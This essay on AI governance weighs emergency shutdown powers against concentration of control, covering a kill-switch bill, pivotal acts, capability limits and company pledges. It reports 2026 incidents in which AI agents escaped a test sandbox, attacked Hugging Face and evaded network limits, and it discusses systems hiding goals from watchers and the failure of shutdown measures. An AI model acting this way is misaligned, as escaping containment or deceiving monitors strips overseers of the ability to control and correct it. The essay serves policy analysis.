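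A stricter rule would let emergency control continue only if a legislature, or several governments, voted to extend it. That would be a sensible protection if the risk were moderate, but if it were high, a deadlocked vote could end a halt while the danger was as great as ever, and a single training run might then cause the catastrophe.

### The July 2026 break-in

A government with powers in reserve has to decide in advance what evidence would justify using them. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. Thousands of its AI agents hacked their way out of their sandbox, a test environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and concluded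 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

Agents that should have been isolated worked together towards something their developer did not want, as people who expect a high-risk world would predict. But OpenAI had told the models to look for advanced ways to break into systems, had failed to contain them, and shut the attack down once it noticed, so to a sceptic it looks like an ordinary, if serious, security failure.

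The break-in should change a government's estimate of the risk only if such an event is more likely in one world than in the other. If it is twice as likely in the high-risk world, a government that gave that world a one-in-six probability should raise it to two in seven, or 29%. Its average estimate of the risk would then rise from 10% to about 16%. If careless testing would make such break-ins equally likely in both worlds, the estimate should not change.

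A lack of incidents can also be misleading, because a capable system may hide its goals while people are watching it. A trigger based on incidents will therefore tend to detect poorly hidden misalignment and miss the most dangerous kind.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack and tightened its security in August. On 20 September another agent, working on an information-search task, got past the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Some 12 minutes passed between the first question that got through and an automatic alert, which an employee acknowledged within another three minutes. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand, according to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI then paused all work with its most capable models.

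In both cases the company itself decided to stop. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it wanted to keep its lead over China. The events of summer and autumn 2026 support Bostrom's doubts about waiting, because four months after a public warning Congress had still not passed a law that let anyone order a shutdown.

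### A trigger written into law

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day. In late November the bill was still in committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

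Rozen (2026) explained in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that the trigger is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model carries out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read broadly, this could cover many ordinary faults. Kahn reported that OpenAI alone has admitted to dozens of incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions online. If officials could act on any of these, they would have wide discretion over which company to stop.

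Other parts of the bill make it too narrow. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July break-in began inside such a test. The bill also covers only systems offered to outside customers, and one of the models involved was unreleased. A system must have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, but a developer's newest and most capable model may have earned nothing yet. So the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it, and would leave out the period before release, when a misaligned system might first try to escape.

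The timing is also poor, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident, while the September agent was online for hours. The secretary of homeland security would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials but would not need their agreement. They all serve under the same president, so consulting them falls well short of the independent consent that Bostrom recommends. A rival Senate bill would leave the switch with the companies instead of the government, but that would do little about a company that didn't want to stop.

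*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) points out that lawmakers have not made clear who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off or when that would be justified. Even if they did, the order might not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what would happen if American officials tried to stop an escaped system by cutting its electricity, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. Officials might not know which computers the system was using, and in two recent cases backup generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

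Colgan and colleagues think cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. It would not stop a superintelligence that had already copied itself elsewhere. They criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This supports at least one part of the argument for a reserve, because somebody has to test the shutdown procedure before an emergency. A government could do much of the preparation, such as mapping data centres and settling the legal questions, without gaining power over what companies build.

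### Limits that companies must earn the right to pass

Another approach is to make stopping the default. Developers would agree on a level of capability and go beyond it only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Development would stop without that evidence, so nobody would have to recognise an emergency in time.

OpenAI's leaders proposed limits of this kind in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said its own pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost", Constantin reported. Several developers would remain, and OpenAI says competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

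To compare models, OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A base model, fresh from pre-training, gives each possible next word or piece of a word a probability. If the probabilities it gives to the pieces that actually come next are p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln pₙ) / n

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Lower is better, so a limit would be a floor that companies promise not to go below until they have met the safety conditions.

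The draft treaty would set its limits by counting chips or computing operations. Perplexity would be a better measure in one respect, because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and quotes a METR researcher who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

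Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable because it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. That could increase the risk of misalignment, since rewarding behaviour that scores well is one way models come to pursue unintended goals.

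Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how large the gap might be. Among open-weight reasoning models, scores on an index combining many benchmarks rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, particularly because developers would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. A slowdown of that size would still be useful, though in Gan's model short delays achieve much less than long ones.

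OpenAI has not said what the first limit should be, what the penalty for crossing it would be, or who would check. Perplexity depends on the text used for the test, and OpenAI's published figures were measured on its own code, which outsiders cannot see. An independent evaluator could test every company's base models on the same secret text, which would make the test harder to game, but each company would have to give that evaluator access to its most valuable unreleased models.

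## How have AI safety researchers, companies and governments handled the trade-off?

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still disagreeing about how to limit AI, but the argument over who should control it is much older. In 2015 OpenAI's founders set out to prevent any one company from controlling AI. Within days, a critic warned them that the AI itself might be the greater danger. Two years later the founders fell out over how much power one of them should have.

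### OpenAI's founding and the argument over openness

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk whether the firm should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman thought that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' messages. In June, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". If it wasn't obvious what that required, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The same email called the mission "individual empowerment", so the plan was to let everyone use AI while a small group made the hardest decisions about it.

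The public announcement in December said more about distribution. In the press release, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), OpenAI's team wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. When Levy asked about villains, Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the few who are not, and that many AIs would probably do the same. He said that if there were only one overwhelmingly powerful AI and a villain got hold of it, nothing could counteract it.

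The blogger Scott Alexander quoted this interview and disagreed with it in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), six days after the announcement. He imagined idealists in the 1920s who fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They invent a version that anyone can build from car parts and send the instructions to every household, even though a small mistake usually causes an explosion that destroys a hemisphere. This prevents a monopoly, but both hemispheres are destroyed within a week.

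Alexander then described a race between a careful AI developer and a careless one. The careless developer works faster because testing takes time, so the careful one can win only with better researchers and ideas. Publishing those ideas gives that advantage away, so openness lets "the most careless person in the world" decide how fast AI advances.

Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and were easy to control, because many people would then have AIs of similar strength and nobody could use a monopoly to dominate the rest. But he thought AI might go from animal-level to far beyond human ability too quickly for a balance of power to form. He also thought that if the first superintelligence was hard to control, it would hardly matter who owned it. He joked that people should weep with joy if a villain managed to control one, since any human control at all would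 be better than he expected.

He also thought the benefit of openness was small. He expected the government to regulate or break up any company that became too powerful. He argued that AI could defeat the American military before anyone noticed only if progress were very fast, which is when openness is most dangerous. He thought a world ruled by Google's co-founder would be a much smaller disaster than extinction.

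Alexander judged that entrenched human rule would do very little harm, so under the break-even rule even a fairly small risk of misalignment would justify keeping AI in few hands. His argument is weakest where he relies on the government to restrain whoever has the AI, because the government may be the one that has it. He noted that the United States mostly failed to exploit its position when it was the only nuclear power, but AI might be able to replace soldiers and officials, which an atomic bomb cannot do.

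OpenAI's founders privately conceded much of this within three weeks. In January 2016 Musk forwarded the essay to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that they should become "less open" as the technology advanced. He took the organisation's name as a promise to share AI's benefits with everyone, but not the methods for building it. He wrote that publishing the science was still the right strategy in the short term because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup".

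That August, *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described continuing disagreement about openness among AI safety researchers, many of whom were "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI. Sutskever's answer did nothing to reduce that fear, because if OpenAI was going to keep its most powerful methods to itself, it mattered a great deal who controlled it.

### The founders' quarrel over control

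By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they would need billions of dollars for computing power, which a charity would struggle to raise. OpenAI (2024) published many of their emails from that year in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. In July, Musk forwarded an article about China's ambitions in AI and suggested that it might be another reason to change course. Greg Brockman, another founder, replied with a three-stage path: a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)".

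Musk wanted more than half of the shares and to be chief executive. In an email of 13 September he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. The board would grow to perhaps 16 members, and his share of the votes would fall to 25%, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with. But new directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two directors could stop the board from growing. Because Musk's investment would give him the right to appoint four, he could have kept control for as long as he liked.

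A week later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that they had been wrong to nearly accept. They wrote that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", although he had said he did not want it. One of OpenAI's goals was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. They therefore thought it a bad idea to build a structure "where you could become a dictator if you chose to", especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

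Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, arguing that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual". Staff can restrain a leader only while the leader needs them, and most of the checks on a single national project have the same weakness.

Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about Altman too. They asked why he so much wanted to be chief executive, and how AGI related to his political goals. They also admitted that the hope of making money within two or three years had kept them from raising the question of control earlier. Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018.

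OpenAI selected and framed these emails while Musk was suing it, so they may not represent his side fairly. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins. Even if the selection is one-sided, the emails show that people who founded OpenAI to prevent concentrated power came close to giving one man control of it.

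### Pivotal acts

In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI had to work harder on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." Even if a careful developer wins the race, a careless one may finish second and kill everyone anyway. Some safety researchers concluded that the first careful developer would have to use its AI to stop all the others. They called this a "pivotal act", which the online discussion *Launch a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor fab on earth* explains as a good "gameboard-flipping" action.

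Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the reasoning in *AGI Ruin* (2022):

1. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Soon after the leading developer can build an AI that would destroy the world, several others will be able to do the same.
2. If the leader holds back, or builds only a weak and harmless system, the others will carry on.
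3. Somebody therefore has to align an AI well enough to perform one large task that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one.
4. Yudkowsky knew of no task that would achieve this and that a weak, safe AI could perform.

His usual example was burning all the world's graphics chips. He said he did not recommend this, and used it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would need to be. He also wrote that he would accept a system that completed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. That makes sense only to someone who thinks everyone will almost certainly die otherwise.

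The online discussion about destroying semiconductor factories shows how much the judgement depends on the level of risk. One participant thought that doing so would change the world without obviously improving it. Another replied that if AI would otherwise kill everyone within six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment. For anyone who expects no such catastrophe, the attack would be a crime with almost no benefit.

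A pivotal act would be an extreme form of centralised control. One developer would decide, without a vote or a treaty, who in the world could build advanced AI for as long as the act's effects lasted.

Andrew Critch, another safety researcher, accepted much of this reasoning but argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act makes the world more dangerous. A company that intends to disable its competitors has to hire people willing to treat everyone else as an adversary. Outsiders will stop cooperating with it. As it grows, its staff will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once they have a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them. Some employees will leave and talk, and rival companies will learn that they may be attacked, which will give them more reason to race and take risks.

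Critch agreed that AGI could cause extinction and that some project would probably build an unsafe one if the world let it, but he denied that the leading developer had to be the one to stop this. Before building AGI, that developer would probably have other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. They could then help regulate the technology. Critch also thought humanity should develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones planning to use them. An AI that carried out such an attack might also be deceiving its makers.

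One reader answered that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. People who favour pivotal acts usually do so because they have little hope of persuading governments, and they could accept all of Critch's warnings and still think the alternative less likely to work. Another reader pointed out that Critch had not tried to show that getting all the major governments to act together would be any easier. Critch replied in the discussion of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that his critics were assessing the act as if nothing led up to it, and ignoring the years of fear it would cause beforehand.

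In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions could together change humanity's course through many smaller acts. According to a paraphrase in the sequel's discussion, Yudkowsky objected that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would itself need steps far outside what politicians currently consider acceptable.

In 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and evidence of danger reached outsiders, as Critch had hoped it would. Yet four months later the bill that would let officials order a shutdown was still in committee. That supports the pessimists' view of governments, but it doesn't refute Critch's warning about fear and racing. The warning applies at least as strongly to a national project that aims to stop every rival abroad, because foreign governments have armies and can strike first.

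### Is the AI safety movement seeking power?

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (July 2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a similar criticism of the whole AI safety movement. He argued that it was "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. Its members raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape the values of AI systems, and keep research and models secret. Ngo thought they did this more than most advocacy groups because they care a great deal about results, feel that time is short and concentrate on persuading elites.

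Outsiders cannot check motives, so they judge by the effect on the balance of power and resist. Ngo's examples included public anger at companies that would not release their models, suspicion of billionaire donors, and a movement to speed up open-source AI. He expected the struggles to become fiercer as more people realised how much power AI would bring.

He advised safety advocates to do more to inform the public and prevent extreme concentrations of power. He also advised them to stop thinking it was their job to "ensure" that everything went well, since that leads people to try to control everyone who might spoil the plan. In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested designing proposals to be useless in perhaps 20% of the scenarios that worry their supporters, because covering those scenarios too provokes a disproportionate backlash. A plan that tries to cover nearly every scenario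 may need far-reaching controls, such as the draft treaty's monitoring of any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips.

Several readers found this odd coming from an OpenAI employee. They said his company was seeking far more power than any campaign group, and that some of what he called power-seeking was an attempt to stop OpenAI. Ngo added a note about his job, and argued that society already expects big companies to want power and distrusts them for it. Others doubted his comparison with other movements, such as environmentalism, which has also tried to reorganise whole economies.

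A better objection was that people who ask the government to restrict AI gain hardly any power themselves. Ngo answered that many of the movement's proposals would in effect let safety advocates decide which models to allow. The objection does show that most advocates aren't seeking power for themselves, but it doesn't make their proposals any safer, because a government that gains too much power is just as hard to remove if its advisers were selfless.

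A later reviewer called the post basically irrelevant, arguing that American politics makes almost every prominent issue partisan, so AI safety would have become divisive however modestly its supporters behaved. If so, Ngo's advice may protect the movement's reputation less than he hoped, but his point that nobody can verify a powerful actor's good intentions still holds.

### Flawed regulation or none

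Many of the same people had argued about government in April 2024, after *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (Tabarrok, 2024) warned against relying on regulators. A reader objected that private firms care only about next quarter's profits. Maxwell Tabarrok replied that a farmer about to retire won't exhaust the soil in the final season, because that would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has nothing to sell. But owners' interest in a high share price is little protection against a disaster that would leave no shareholders alive.

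Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, said that supporters of regulation already knew how often it fails or serves the companies it should restrain. He said they still wanted to try it because "worlds that don't regulate AGI are even more doomed". He compared regulation to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

Ngo distrusted that form of argument and borrowed a reply from the researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advised people convinced of doom to "try not to mess anything up". On this view, humanity probably loses anyway if the pessimists are right. Its best hope is that they are wrong, in which case their drastic action could ruin things. Ngo added that people who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% had been natural allies of those who put it above 80%, but might not be any longer, because the rules that the second group considered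 sufficient could lead to totalitarianism or put alignment in the hands of governments that would do it worse than companies.

Kokotajlo's comparison with surgery works only if the patient is very ill, so it won't persuade anyone who thinks the risk from AI is moderate. But Garrabrant's advice is also too general. Unless catastrophe is certain, even a pessimist benefits from an action that lowers the risk from 80% to 60%, and leaving things alone offers little protection if the pessimist is right.

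Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who co-wrote *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*) offered a more exact test. About 0.7% of people die each year. If AGI would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of everyone dying by at least 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. Barnett put the total risk at not much more than 10%, so the pause would need to remove about a fourteenth of it. He found that plausible but doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would help. Kokotajlo thought a one-year pause around the time of AGI would improve the odds by ten percentage points or more. The two were much closer on whether a short pause could be justified than their general attitudes to regulation suggest.

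Kokotajlo wanted only some kinds of new regulation. At a minimum, he wanted companies to tell the public what their internal systems could do, so that no one could run a secret AGI project, and to publish their reasons for believing those systems safe. His most ambitious proposal was to confine AGI research to a single United Nations project, in which many countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. The disclosure rules would make power harder to abuse, with few drawbacks. The single project would prevent racing but put all of AGI in one place.

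He also feared a pause that exempted the largest companies, and said that disillusionment about this was part of why he had left OpenAI. One participant in the discussion thought that extinction would be better than a stagnant totalitarian state, and that closed development would almost certainly lead to one. Another, Wei Dai, had family experience of totalitarianism and supported a pause partly to gain time to prevent it. Fear of tyranny can therefore lead people to support opposite policies, depending on whether they expect it to come from the restrictions or from AGI itself.

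In 2025 Kokotajlo said he had taken the concentration of power too lightly. He was still very worried about misalignment, so his change of view is more significant than a sceptic's would be.

### Anthropic's plans and its critics

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) made the company's plans depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. In its optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control an AI much more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then try to prove that safety techniques were failing and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop dangerous development. It would assume that the pessimistic scenario might be true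 until it had good evidence to the contrary.

This resembles a plan to hold strong powers in reserve, except that a company would do much of the work of detecting the danger. Its researchers can study the most capable models from the inside, which few officials can. But the company would also have to announce that it could not safely keep developing its own products. *Core Views* also acknowledged that some safety research requires frontier models, and that building them may speed up the race.

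Anthropic has also tried to make its models refuse to help with a power grab. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character and priorities it wants the model to have, Anthropic notes that people who seized power illegitimately in the past needed many others to cooperate. It says Claude should refuse to cooperate, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution forbids absolutely. Claude can refuse to take part, but the constitution also tells it not to resist human oversight through deception or sabotage.

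Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI and was giving his own opinion, praised this section in July 2026 but thought relying on it was "doomed to fail". In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he pointed out that a model working in a classified facility sees very little of the outside world. Unlike a human employee, who can read the news and talk to neighbours, it may have no way to tell that its task is part of a coup. Armed forces will also want systems that follow predictable rules, so they will press developers for versions that refuse less. Barak also would not want AI systems to decide for themselves to leak secrets, even for a good cause.

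He would rather use AI to watch the government. An AI monitor could read far more documents than any human inspector, and showing it secrets would be safer because officials could erase its memory afterwards. Courts, legislators, journalists and citizens would need strong models too. These arguments make a persuasive case for better oversight, but a weaker one against building refusals into models. Somebody still has to stop a coup after a monitor reports it, and that would be easier if military AI refused at least the most blatant orders to take part.

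Barak describes the wider problem as a choice between control and distribution. Restricting access to AI guards against some disasters but makes others more likely, so he wants restrictions to address specific, measurable risks. He is optimistic about alignment because current models' faults are usually related to the task they were given, and he sees little sign that models secretly pursue their own goals. Someone who expected scheming to appear suddenly would accept broader restrictions.

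Other critics said Anthropic was adding to the danger it warned about. A statement that the Center for AI Safety organised on 18 November 2026 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, the Center reported in *AISN #86* (2026).

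In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down alone removes only about a quarter as much risk as a common rule would. This gives Anthropic a partial defence, since it can reasonably say that a pause by itself achieves much less than legislation, which Amodei has proposed. But a quarter of a large reduction is still worth having, so giving up the commitment is a real loss. It also removes one of the few ways outsiders could have tested whether the company would act on its pessimistic scenario.

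### The White House Accord and the Trump–Xi talks

Governments have been more cautious about centralising than many researchers expected. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The commitments are voluntary. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

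The accord sets shared rules without centralising control. The signatories remain separate businesses, and their commitments are voluntary and give no official the final say over who may train a model, so the accord adds very little danger of entrenchment. It also does little about racing, since it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its main value may come from the auditors, if they learn enough to tell the government whether stronger measures are necessary. The accord could lead to centralised control only if later laws made the standards compulsory and let officials exclude companies that failed them.

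The United States and China have agreed on even less. After a summit in September, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks mentioned that agreement, Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

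These talks have not produced enforceable shared rules or a halt. Neither country has accepted inspections or a limit on training. An incident channel could still be useful if the risk is moderate, since each government would mainly need to know that the other's accident is not an attack. It would be much too weak if the risk is high, because by the time one side reported that it had lost control of a superintelligence, the other might be unable to do anything about it.

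"Human control" also leaves open which humans. A dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would satisfy the Chinese wording, and so would a parliament.

### The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

On 25 November Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

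Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished letting it govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task. A passenger who lets a car choose its route gives up no say over the traffic laws. The distinction is less clear when many tasks add up. If AI systems come to write the budgets, assess the evidence and advise every minister, people may keep the formal right to decide while depending on AI for nearly everything they know. Kulveit and colleagues describe this gradual loss of influence, which could happen without anyone proposing to hand over power.

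The employees' reported view would change the trade-off in a different way, because anyone who believes that a well-aligned superintelligence would govern better than people may see giving it control as a cure for human tyranny. But an AI government that nobody could remove would also be entrenched, and if its alignment had a hidden fault, people would have given up the means to correct it.

OpenAI's leaders took the firmest public position. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman wrote five days after the Axios report that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If they mean it, they would have to support a halt should alignment prove impossible. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would do so. Neither company has accepted an outside body with the power to decide when alignment has proved impossible.
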